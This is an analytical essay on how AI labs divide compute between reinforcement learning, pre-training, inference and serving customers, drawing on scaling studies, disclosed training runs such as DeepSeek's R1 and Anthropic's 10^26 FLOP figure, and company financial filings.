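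Ord found about the same slope as in the o1 inference chart for Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on a similar competition, and for several OpenAI models on a set of visual puzzles. He also noted that with other combinations of model, method and test, scores rise more slowly or level off below 80%. The slope is common on problems that need a lot of reasoning, but there is no good reason to expect it for every kind of work.

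### How far reinforcement learning scales

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran the largest open study of the other o1 chart, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip). They trained models on mathematics problems and measured the share they solved among 1,000 problems held back from training. Results for a given model and method followed an S-shaped curve:

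gain so far / total possible gain = 1 / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

C is the RL compute used so far. The model's total possible gain is the distance from its starting score to a ceiling, A, and Cmid is the compute at which it has made half that gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises, and Khatri and colleagues fitted a value close to 2 for their best method in one set of runs. With B at 2, the model has made 10% of its gain at a third of Cmid, 90% at three times Cmid and 99% at ten times, so more of the same training adds almost nothing after that.

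The curve was fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model. Extended to 100,000 GPU-hours, it closely matched the rest of the run. A lab that can make this kind of prediction can stop weak methods early and so use less compute on experiments for each improvement it finds.

Methods differed in their ceilings as well as their speed. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, while repeated runs differed by only about two points. Allowing the model to write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, had a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and overtook it using a sixth as much RL compute.

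When more RL barely improves a model, the lab therefore has to change something else. It can look for a better method, which takes experiments. It can also use a larger model or allow longer answers, which both make every customer's question more expensive to answer.

These results come mainly from mathematics, with some programming, and from models that answer in a single response. Khatri and colleagues left agents to future work. Cheng and colleagues fitted the same kind of curves and found that how well the curves predicted later training depended on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

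### Better reasoning or longer reasoning

Ord argues that RL works mostly by making longer reasoning useful. His main evidence is a comparison of Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 3.6, the non-reasoning model from which Anthropic probably made it. With answers of the same length, Sonnet 3.7 did only slightly better. Most of its improvement came from being able to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens. Ord suggests that RL added roughly 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models, while letting them reason at full length made each use about 30 times as expensive.

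*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, a 2026 study of competitive programming, fits this account. During RL, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the average number of reasoning tokens. This trend doesn't show how much of the gain came from length, since a model may learn to reason both better and longer during training.

Ord then compared the slopes of the two o1 charts. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference compute. Raising accuracy from 20% to 80% through RL alone would therefore take a 10,000-fold increase. A later chart, covering o1 and o3, shows accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over that range.

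Ord found that o3, which used about ten times as much RL as o1, needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score. Ten times more RL therefore had about the same effect as three times more inference, and it saves compute every time a customer uses the model. By Ord's figures, longer reasoning explains most of the jump from ordinary models to reasoning models, but later rounds of RL also improved the reasoning per token.

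The compute needed for these later rounds depends on how much RL a lab already does. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, ten times more RL raises total training compute by about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In November 2025 Ord thought that xAI had reached that point and that the other leading labs were not far behind. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before RL needed too much compute to scale much further.

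His most striking estimate, and his weakest, is that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the improvement from one generation of GPT models to the next, which took about 100 times more pre-training. He assumes that 100 times more training is worth 1,000 times more inference, then squares the 1,000 because RL is half as effective. Jones found that in Hex, 100 times more training is worth only about 225 times more inference, and squaring that gives roughly 50,000 instead of a million. Neither number is very reliable, because the calculation combines results from a board game, older language models and one mathematics competition.

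One reply to Ord's broader conclusion is that labs have a strong incentive to find a more efficient method instead of running the present one a million times longer. The results of Khatri and colleagues show how much a change of method can do. Epoch AI replied that the cost of a given capability falls quickly and that there is little data on RL. Models have kept improving quickly since Ord wrote, but better methods or longer reasoning could explain that.

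Ord's slopes also imply a larger role for RL than his conclusion suggests. If RL is half as effective as inference, the rule for the best split of a fixed budget gives it half as much compute. A model whose customers use twice its pre-training compute would then justify as much compute for RL as for pre-training. The reasoning model in the earlier example, which processes ten trillion tokens a day, reaches that level in 12 days. The rule probably overstates RL's share, since it assumes that RL never reaches a ceiling and ignores the extra compute that longer rollouts need. Still, a lab with many customers has good reason to keep increasing RL well past the point where it takes little compute.

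### Agents and long tasks

An agent that works for hours can use extra compute in more ways than a model that answers one question. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways. With 100 agents, these were to let them all work alone and keep the best result, put them all in one team, or run ten separate teams of ten. Members of a team shared notes on a forum and had no manager. Each agent ran Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, for 12 hours and could have its work scored at any time. The 12 tasks included writing fast code for chips, formalising a mathematical proof and finding ways to exploit a browser.

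Adding more agents that worked alone soon brought little further improvement. The best of 50 achieved at least 81% of the improvement that 100 brought. A single team's scores rose at first as it grew, but on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tested this, a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64. Ten teams of ten outscored the single team of 100 on all four tasks, by 8% to 30%. They also outscored 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and by an average of 27% across all 12.

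Their explanation is a formula for the expected best result when a budget of B agents forms teams of k:

best result ≈ average + spread × √(2 × ln(B / k))

The average and the spread (standard deviation) are those of one team's score. The last factor grows even more slowly than a logarithm. In the exact version of the formula, going from 10 attempts to 100 raises the best result by about one standard deviation, and going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by about 0.7 more.

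On a task of classifying the nodes of a network, a single agent averaged 52.1 points with a spread of 11.8, and a team of ten averaged 79.0 with a spread of 8.5. The formula predicts a score of about 82 for the best of 100 agents and about 92 for the best of ten teams. The teams come out ahead because teamwork adds more to the average score than is lost by having ten attempts to choose from instead of 100. The actual gap between the two methods was somewhat larger than predicted. The formula correctly predicted which method would win on nine of the 12 tasks.

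Running the same agent for longer did little. On the network task, the average score rose from 52.0 after 6 hours to 52.7 after 12, well short of the gain of about 3.4 points needed to justify the extra compute. Two agents working together for 6 hours used as much compute as one agent running for 12, and gained 5.4 points. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar limit for five models in four areas of work. Accuracy generally improved at first as sessions grew longer, then levelled off or fell, though in some cases it fluctuated or fell from the start. The agents in that test had to keep working until they had used the whole budget, so the results may not apply to agents that can stop when they finish.

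Wang and colleagues also compared their Qwen teams with GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, at equal dollar cost. The Qwen teams won on four of eight tasks. On the proof task, eight Qwen teams scored 52.0, while five GPT-5.6-sol agents scored 47.9 for the same total price. GPT-5.6-sol's results varied little from run to run, so extra runs added little.

This comparison is from a customer's perspective, and a lab would reach a different answer. Wang and colleagues priced the Qwen agents by chip time and GPT-5.6-sol by what OpenAI charges for tokens. If OpenAI earned three to five times its compute cost, as Dylan Patel's figures imply for Anthropic at its best, five GPT-5.6-sol agents would cost OpenAI as much as about two Qwen teams, compared with eight for a customer. The comparison also leaves out the cost of training either model.

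All these experiments measure how much a given amount of compute improves performance on tasks that a computer can score. No benchmark measures how many customers want such tasks done, how long they will wait or what they will pay, which also affect how a lab divides its compute between training and inference.

### When longer reasoning does not help

Extra reasoning can also make answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes five tasks built to find conditions in which models become less accurate as they reason longer. The same models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests however long they reasoned, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the problem.

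Reasoning becomes too long at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and about 8,000 on hard ones, according to *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026). The study tracked cases in which a model changed its answer as it reasoned, since a model can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Snell and colleagues found a similar problem in 2024, when their model for revising answers turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones. They dealt with this by choosing among all the versions instead of taking the last.

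Some questions need hardly any reasoning. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models answering questions about images generally did worse when they had to stop reasoning after 300 tokens, which suggests that the longer reasoning had been useful. But on a test about everyday scenes, and often on one about misleading images, the models did as well or better with the limit.

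The study proposes a simple classifier that decides whether a question needs reasoning. If reasoning makes an answer ten times as long and only 40% of questions benefit from it, a lab that uses reasoning for every question needs 10 units of compute per question, while a lab that uses it only where it helps needs an average of 4.6. The second lab could serve the same customers with less than half the chips, provided that the classifier uses little compute and is rarely wrong.

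## Disclosed training runs: inference inside training

Labs use computing power for long reasoning during training as well as when serving customers, because a reasoning model learns from its own attempts. Estimates of how much they use in training depend on how reinforcement learning (RL) uses chips and on the few figures that developers have published about particular models.

### One step of reinforcement learning

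DeepSeek has described its procedure in unusual detail. At each step in training R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1, the model attempted 32 problems 16 times each. A program scored the answers, for example by comparing a final number with the known solution. The training software then compared each attempt with the others at the same problem:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

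If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The software changes the weights so that the tokens in the right attempts become slightly more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, for a total of 5.3 million attempts.

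By the 2N and 6N rules, training on a token takes three times as much arithmetic as generating it. Generation still tends to take longer, because the model has to generate tokens one after another, while the update processes all the tokens of a finished attempt together. If, for example, generation runs at 5% of a chip's peak speed and the update at 30%, generation takes 2/0.05 = 40 units of chip time per token and the update takes 6/0.30 = 20, so generation takes two thirds of the total.

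Longer reasoning increases generation's share of chip time. The intermediate results stored for each attempt take up more memory, so a chip can work on fewer attempts at once and uses less of its arithmetic capacity. If generation falls to 2% of peak speed, it takes five sixths of the chip time. Chips also have to wait for the longest attempts. When most attempts end after 8,000 tokens but a few continue to 32,000, many chips have little to do for three quarters of the generation time. Applied Compute's queue avoids much of this wait, but the model then trains on attempts from a slightly older version of itself.

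Some of the generated text has no training value, because when all 16 attempts at a problem get the same score, every advantage is zero. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, all 16 attempts fail 44% of the time.

Nobody outside the labs knows the efficiency of RL with any precision. Denain and Wu assume in their main text that chips run at 5% to 20% of their peak speed, but the simulation in their appendix uses 1% to 10%. The same number of operations would take two to five times as much chip time at the lower range.

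DeepSeek generated its rollouts with vLLM, an open-source program that many companies use to serve models. Generating rollouts and serving customers require the same chips and software, so a lab can move capacity between them fairly easily. Pre-training is harder to fit around customer demand because thousands of chips have to exchange updates constantly. Rollouts can also run in larger batches than customer requests because nobody is waiting for the answer.

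### What developers reported in 2025

DeepSeek's figures for R1 are the most complete. In *Nature* in September 2025, the company reported using 147,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips to train R1-Zero and R1 and generate some of their training data, which would cost $294,000 at $2 an hour. The underlying model, V3, had taken 2.79 million GPU-hours, so turning it into a reasoning model added about 5%. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the RL stage cost about $1 million. That was at least three times too high for a well-documented open model, which is a reason to be cautious about estimates for closed models.

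When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it reported using ten times as much training compute as for o1, and the context made clear that it meant RL compute. It gave no figure for o1, so the ratio shows how fast RL compute was growing but not its share of the total.

In its July 2025 presentation of Grok 4, xAI showed a chart in which RL used about as much compute as pre-training, and about ten times as much as RL for the previous model, Grok 3. The chart had no units. If xAI was counting chip-hours, and RL ran at 10% of peak speed and pre-training at 25%, RL used only 40% as many operations as pre-training. Either ratio is far above R1's 5%.

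Epoch AI estimated in September 2025, without a figure from OpenAI, that GPT-5 had used less total training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. It reasoned that more RL on a smaller model brought larger gains per dollar than another very large pre-training run, and that OpenAI could not expand RL fast enough to make up the difference in compute before release. Epoch expected GPT-6 to reverse the decline as OpenAI's supply of chips grew.

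### Anthropic's figure for 2026

The newest disclosures came out of a debate about how to slow AI development. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), in which he disclosed the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

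Loss measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token. A loss of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.761 to about 47%. RL comes after pretraining and does not affect this loss.

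On the day Anthropic disclosed the loss curve, co-founder Sam McCandlish announced that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many considerably less, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). McCandlish confirmed in a follow-up that the total includes RL, as cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong.

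That is a small amount for a company of Anthropic's size. At 25% of an H100's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, 10^26 FLOP takes about 112 million chip-hours, or $225 million at $2 an hour. If half of the operations were RL at 10% of peak speed, the cost would be about $390 million. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by You for Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A run of that size would therefore have cost 2% to 4% of that quarter's spending.

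Kaplan's explanation is that better methods have contributed more to recent progress than larger runs. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Chinese outlet 机器之心's account of his post, he suggests that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. He adds that compute remains perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all need a lot of it.

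It is unclear whether the 10^26 figure covers Anthropic's strongest models. McCandlish was describing "most of the Claude models we released this year", and said only that some of these had advanced the frontier. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training compute, pointed out that this wording leaves room for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, to have used more, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. The models that advanced the frontier with less compute could be earlier Opus models. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

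Nesov's reading of the wording is sound, but his numbers are less reliable. He had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 series too, and the announcement led him to halve his estimate of the computing capacity behind it, from 50,000 H100s to 25,000. Anthropic named no models, so the safest conclusion is that several Claude models that were among the best available at release took less than 10^26 FLOP, while the newest Fable may have taken several times more.

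### Did pre-training stall?

Two common explanations for the modest size of these runs are that labs found better uses for their chips in RL and experiments, and that they had only paused the growth of pre-training until new data centres opened. The loss figures help distinguish between these explanations, especially alongside capability scores from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks.

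| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Claude model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

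The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

Up to the end of 2025, the figures fit the first explanation well. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to RL. GPT-4.5, which had a much larger pre-training run, had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. The scores also reflect the longer reasoning that o1 and o3 do on each problem, so they do not measure the effect of RL compute alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's pre-training barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

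In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the evaluation group METR analysed OpenAI's data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached a loss of 0.761 and an unreleased OpenAI model 0.732.

This looks like the end of a pause, but larger runs alone can't explain it. GPT-4.5 used about ten times the compute of GPT-4, and its loss was about 0.03 lower than GPT-4o's, which was close to GPT-4's. At that rate, going from GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would have taken about four more tenfold increases, or over 10,000 times the compute. That figure may be too high, because GPT-4.5 may have been an inefficient run, but any plausible correction would still leave it above what OpenAI could have bought. Most of the improvement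 must therefore have come from better data and methods.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports a small experiment that combined each year's typical public training recipe from 2019 to 2025 with each year's typical public dataset, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model design and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. These were the experiment's largest runs, ten million times smaller than 10^26 FLOP, so the ratio may be different at the frontier.

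The test text may also exaggerate the acceleration. OpenAI measured loss on code from its own codebase, and a model that trains on more code will predict code better without necessarily improving as much at other things. The test set is small, and Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but says the change of tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may have distorted the earlier part of the curve. According to 机器之心, METR found no comparable acceleration in OpenAI's capability scores, so part of the fall in loss has not yet led to more capable models.

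In *gw's Shortform*, on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the cause was OpenAI's two years of failed attempts to scale up pre-training, not a change of strategy or a shortage of data centres. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming together. In gw's account, once OpenAI had solved the problems, it could apply its accumulated ideas and use the computing capacity it had built up in the meantime. The timing fits, since outsiders usually estimate that a very large run takes three to four months, and five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to be certain of it.

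Anthropic's curve gives gw's account some support, because it suggests that OpenAI's long plateau had causes specific to OpenAI. If new data centres had ended a general pause, loss should have started falling much faster at both companies. Anthropic's loss fell by 0.063 in the 37 months from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by another 0.025 in the seven months to its unreleased November model. Its rate of decline about doubled, while OpenAI's rose sevenfold. Even the doubling may be an overestimate, because the chart shows the unreleased model at an earlier point in its life than the released ones.

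Larger runs are still possible in 2026. Nesov guesses that the run Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 will take 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. At the prices used above, that would cost $3.4 billion, about a third of the company's compute spending in the third quarter. A run of that size would be strong evidence of renewed growth in pre-training. For now, the evidence is a falling loss, and Raschka still wants to see OpenAI's chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

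### What a figure for one run leaves out

Anthropic's figure does not show that frontier models have become cheap to develop. Final runs take only a minority of research compute, so a lab can keep each one small while its total spending rises fourfold a year. A rival starting from nothing would also have to run the experiments that led to the efficient method, unless it could learn the method from others.

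Compute is difficult to count even within a single run. Nesov suspects that both OpenAI and Anthropic now continue pre-training an existing model instead of starting over for each release. Suppose a lab uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train one model and another 4 × 10^25 to turn it into the next. The second run alone is well below 10^26, but the second model took 1.2 × 10^26 in total. Labs can also train a smaller model on text generated by a larger one, and may or may not add the larger model's training, or the inference that generated the text, to the smaller one's total. Denain and Wu count a shared base model once when they add up a company's final runs, which gives the right total for spending but doesn't determine how much compute to attribute to each model.

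FLOP estimates also depend on the number format. An H100 performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so the same chip-hours can give FLOP totals that differ by a factor of two. Nesov had assumed 8-bit training for the Opus 4 series and now suspects 16-bit, which is partly why his estimate changed.

Companies also choose what to publish, and when. Pachocki released OpenAI's losses to support a proposal to base common limits on loss. Anthropic objects that such limits would push labs towards heavy RL on smaller models, and its figures illustrate the objection. Since June 2026 it has also asked regulators to lower the compute threshold for large developers' models from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, a request that is more persuasive if strong models fall below the higher threshold. Both companies therefore have reasons to publish evidence selectively, though not to fabricate it.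 IT之家 reports that McCandlish acknowledged a competitive disadvantage in publishing the figure, which makes the figure somewhat more credible.

The largest remaining unknown about these 2026 runs is RL's share of their compute. Loss excludes RL entirely, and Anthropic's 10^26 limit combines it with pre-training. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, the sets of tasks and graders on which its models practise, but the number of rollouts cannot be worked out from the number of environments. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk-assessment teams, so that they can monitor measures such as how it allocates compute. Those evaluators could separate rollouts from pre-training, which nobody outside the company can do now.

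## Company accounts: research compute and serving compute

Company accounts only allow a broad division between spending on research compute and spending on serving customers; they don't separate rollouts from pre-training. According to the available figures, this split has moved in opposite directions at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What four companies spent

The table shows each company's spending on research compute and serving compute. Serving's share is its fraction of the two combined, except for Anthropic in 2026, where it is a fraction of total compute spending.

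| Company and period | Research | Serving | Serving's share | Source and method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $2 billion | 29% | Estimates by Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $8 billion | About $8 billion | About 50% | Epoch AI's even split of OpenAI's chips, applied to a total of about $17 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% | Epoch AI, from press reports; serving inferred from the gross margin |
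| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | Over half of $8.9 billion | Under $3 billion | Under 33% | Stock-market filing, as Downing reports it; the serving share is an estimate |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% | Epoch AI, from the company's prospectus |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% | Epoch AI, from the company's prospectus |

OpenAI's figures for 2025 are the least direct. Greg Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times what it spent in 2025, according to Epoch AI. That puts the 2025 total at about $17 billion. Epoch AI counts the capacity a developer uses, whoever owns it, so its even split between research and serving applies to chips, not dollars. Dividing the $17 billion equally assumes that a research chip costs the same as a serving chip.

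For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch used figures that the news site The Information reported that December. Anthropic expected $4.5 billion of revenue and had spent $4.1 billion on training its models, which Epoch takes to mean all research compute. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, was 40%. Direct costs were therefore the other 60%, or $2.7 billion, and Epoch treats all of that as inference. This could be too high, because direct costs may include expenses such as customer support, or too low, if they leave out the cost of serving free users.

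Epoch's total of $6.8 billion for 2025 is more reliable than the split. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $4.4 billion for the first nine months of the year, which leaves $2.4 billion for the fourth quarter. That is plausible because it falls between the earlier average of $1.5 billion a quarter and the roughly $3.4 billion spent in the next quarter.

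The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1*, filed on 26 October 2026. Companies file this document in the United States before they sell shares to the public. The two thirds of the computing bill that was not spent on serving customers may include uses other than research.

MiniMax and Z.ai both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their prospectuses give much more detail than OpenAI has published. Their serving shares are low mainly because their sales were small, at $53 million for MiniMax and $27 million for Z.ai in the periods shown. Both also publish most of their models, so other companies can run them on their own chips, and that inference appears in neither company's accounts. Research compute took a broadly similar share of all expenses at these small Chinese labs (45% at MiniMax and 59% at Z.ai) and at Anthropic, a larger American lab (42% in 2025).

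### Accounting choices behind the shares

OpenAI's serving share rose from 29% to about 50% in a year, while Anthropic's seems to have fallen from 40% to less than 33%. This pattern may come from differences in bookkeeping rather than a business reason.

The most obvious problem is free users, because a company can treat the compute that answers them either as a direct cost of its service or as marketing, on the grounds that they may become customers. Suppose a lab spends $5 billion on compute for research, $3 billion on compute for paying customers and $2 billion on compute for free users. Serving takes half of the total. If the lab books free use as marketing, an analyst who infers serving compute from the gross margin will find only $3 billion out of $8 billion, or 38%.

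An omission like this is unlikely to explain the rise in serving's share of OpenAI's compute. Epoch found $2 billion of spending on serving in 2024, and would have had to miss another $3 billion for serving to have already taken half of the compute that year.

Serving's share of compute fell less at Anthropic, and uncounted spending on free users could more easily explain the fall. Keeping the share at 40% in the first half of 2026 would have taken about $3.6 billion, some $600 million more than a third of Anthropic's compute bill. With over $16 billion of revenue in those six months, Anthropic could well have spent that $600 million on free users. But this would explain the fall only if the 2026 figure leaves free users out and the earlier one includes them. If both leave them out, both shares are too low and the fall remains.

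Sales through other companies' clouds also complicate the comparison. Epoch includes the partners' chips in Anthropic's total, where they make up roughly 10%, but excludes Microsoft's chips from OpenAI's total, though they equal as much as a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. Adding Microsoft's chips would raise OpenAI's serving share from 50% to as much as 60%, while removing the partners' chips would lower Anthropic's from 33% to about 26%. Either change would treat the two companies alike and widen the gap between their serving shares.

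Accounting could therefore explain much of the change at Anthropic, but it probably makes the difference between the two companies look smaller than it is.

### Free users and paying programmers

InterCapital, an investment firm, estimates that businesses provide about 85% of Anthropic's revenue, and describes OpenAI's mix as the inverse, dominated by consumers. When a model reasons for longer, a business that pays by the token pays more, but someone who uses ChatGPT for free or for a flat monthly fee costs OpenAI more without paying more. If OpenAI has to answer far more questions than Anthropic for each dollar it earns, it needs more serving chips for the same revenue.

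This helps explain why OpenAI's serving share is higher than Anthropic's. It does less to explain the change at Anthropic, which already sold mainly to businesses in 2025. A better explanation for that change is that Anthropic began to earn much more from each chip serving customers.

According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion, which implies about $4.8 billion in the first quarter. Revenue for the half-year was therefore about $16.4 billion, seven times the 2025 half-year average. Serving compute cost less than $3 billion, at most 2.2 times its 2025 half-year average.

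| | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | About $16.4 billion |
| Serving compute | $2.7 billion | Under $3 billion |
| Serving compute per dollar of revenue | 60 cents | Under 18 cents |

If serving had still cost 60 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would have needed $9.8 billion for it, more than its entire compute bill, including research. Even if the 2026 figure leaves out $600 million of free use, the cost is only about 22 cents per dollar of revenue, so the improvement does not depend on how Anthropic accounts for its free users.

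Outside estimates of inference costs are close to what the accounts suggest. According to the trade publication R&D World, SemiAnalysis estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic's gross margin on inference had risen from 38% to more than 70%, partly because token costs had fallen. SemiAnalysis later estimated the margin on one model, Opus 4.8, at more than 85%. Those margins correspond to costs of 62 cents, under 30 cents and under 15 cents per dollar of revenue.

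Anthropic spent more than $4.5 billion on research compute in six months, compared with $4.1 billion in all of 2025. Higher earnings per chip made this increase possible but don't fully explain it. In the model of serving and research given earlier, a lab whose chips earn more from customers should move chips from research to serving. So either research also became more valuable, or Anthropic had too few customers at its prices to fill more chips.

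AI-assisted research is one possible reason. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get more done with AI has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more chips, since people with ideas need compute to test them. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

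If a unit of progress is worth k dollars to the lab, one more unit of research compute is worth:

0.45 × k × (labour / research compute)^0.55

The lab should add research compute until the value of adding more equals what the same chips would earn from customers. The best ratio of labour to compute then depends only on k and those earnings. If AI tools double the amount of research work done and nothing else changes, research compute should double as well.

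Under the same formula, the best amount of research compute depends heavily on how much serving earns. If earnings per chip double while k stays the same, the best amount of research compute falls by 72%. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of serving compute more than tripled, so faster researchers alone do little to explain its research compute. The value of progress must have risen as well. That seems likely, because a better model is worth more to a company with seven times the revenue.

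It is harder to judge how deliberate this was. If research gets whatever chips customers leave over, as Amodei describes, its share should fall when sales grow unexpectedly fast. Anthropic's sales grew very fast, yet research seems to have gained share. The company could have used its higher margins to cut prices sharply and serve many more people, but Nolan reports that price reductions and contractual discounts took only about $600 million off revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Keeping prices high while research grew favors medium-term advantage over this year's number of customers, which suggests that the shift was at least partly deliberate.

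### Anthropic's third quarter of 2026

Anthropic added its third-quarter results to the filing in early November. Compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the three months to September, or 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion and compute spending by about $4.3 billion, or about 79 cents for each additional dollar of revenue. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before.

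Sacra points out that these percentages cover both research and serving, so not all of the 58 cents per dollar of revenue goes to serving customers. The percentages also depend on the price of chips as well as their number. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes about half of the quarter's bill to capacity that Anthropic took on short contracts. Anthropic wrote in the filing that such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than its multi-year deals.

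If the premium was 50%, the same chips would have cost $3.3 billion on long contracts instead of $5 billion, and compute would have taken 48% of the quarter's revenue, the same as in the second quarter. The real premium is unknown, and Anthropic may have used some short-term capacity in the second quarter too, but a moderate premium could explain the whole increase. The price reductions that Nolan reports explain less, because another $600 million of revenue would still have left the ratio at 56%.

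The second quarter may also have looked unusually good. Analytics Drift, a newsletter, cites a SpaceX filing showing that Anthropic paid a reduced rate in May and June while it moved onto SpaceX's Colossus data centre. The full rate is $1.25 billion a month. If the discount was half, paying the full rate in those two months would have raised second-quarter compute costs to 59% of revenue, slightly above the third quarter's figure. Analytics Drift credits the discount with Anthropic's first profitable quarter. Whether the discount raised that quarter's profit depends on how Anthropic accounts for the deal, because American accounting rules normally spread the cost of an operating lease evenly over its term, whatever the company pays in a particular month.

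When chips differ in price, serving's share of the bill also depends on which chips the lab assigns to serving in its accounts, even if its actual use of the chips stays the same. Suppose a lab has 60 chips at $1 an hour and 40 at $1.50, for a total of $120 an hour, and 33 of the 100 chips serve customers. At the average price, serving accounts for 33% of the bill. If the lab assigns the expensive chips to serving first, reasoning that it rented them to meet customer demand, the share is 41%. If it assigns them to research, the share is 28%.

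Short-term compute accounts for $5 billion of the $9.9 billion bill, so this choice could change Anthropic's third-quarter split by much more than the apparent fall since 2025. Anthropic paid a premium for this extra compute rather than meet demand by taking chips from its researchers, so it presumably valued both uses above the short-term price. It has also committed to large long-term purchases that should replace this capacity with cheaper chips.

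Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, according to You, who estimates that compute spending has grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. At these rates, a split measured over a whole year mostly reflects spending in its last few months.

### Where the research money goes

Denain and Wu put the final training runs of released models at 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. OpenAI spent about four times as much on serving customers and more than nine times as much on other research.

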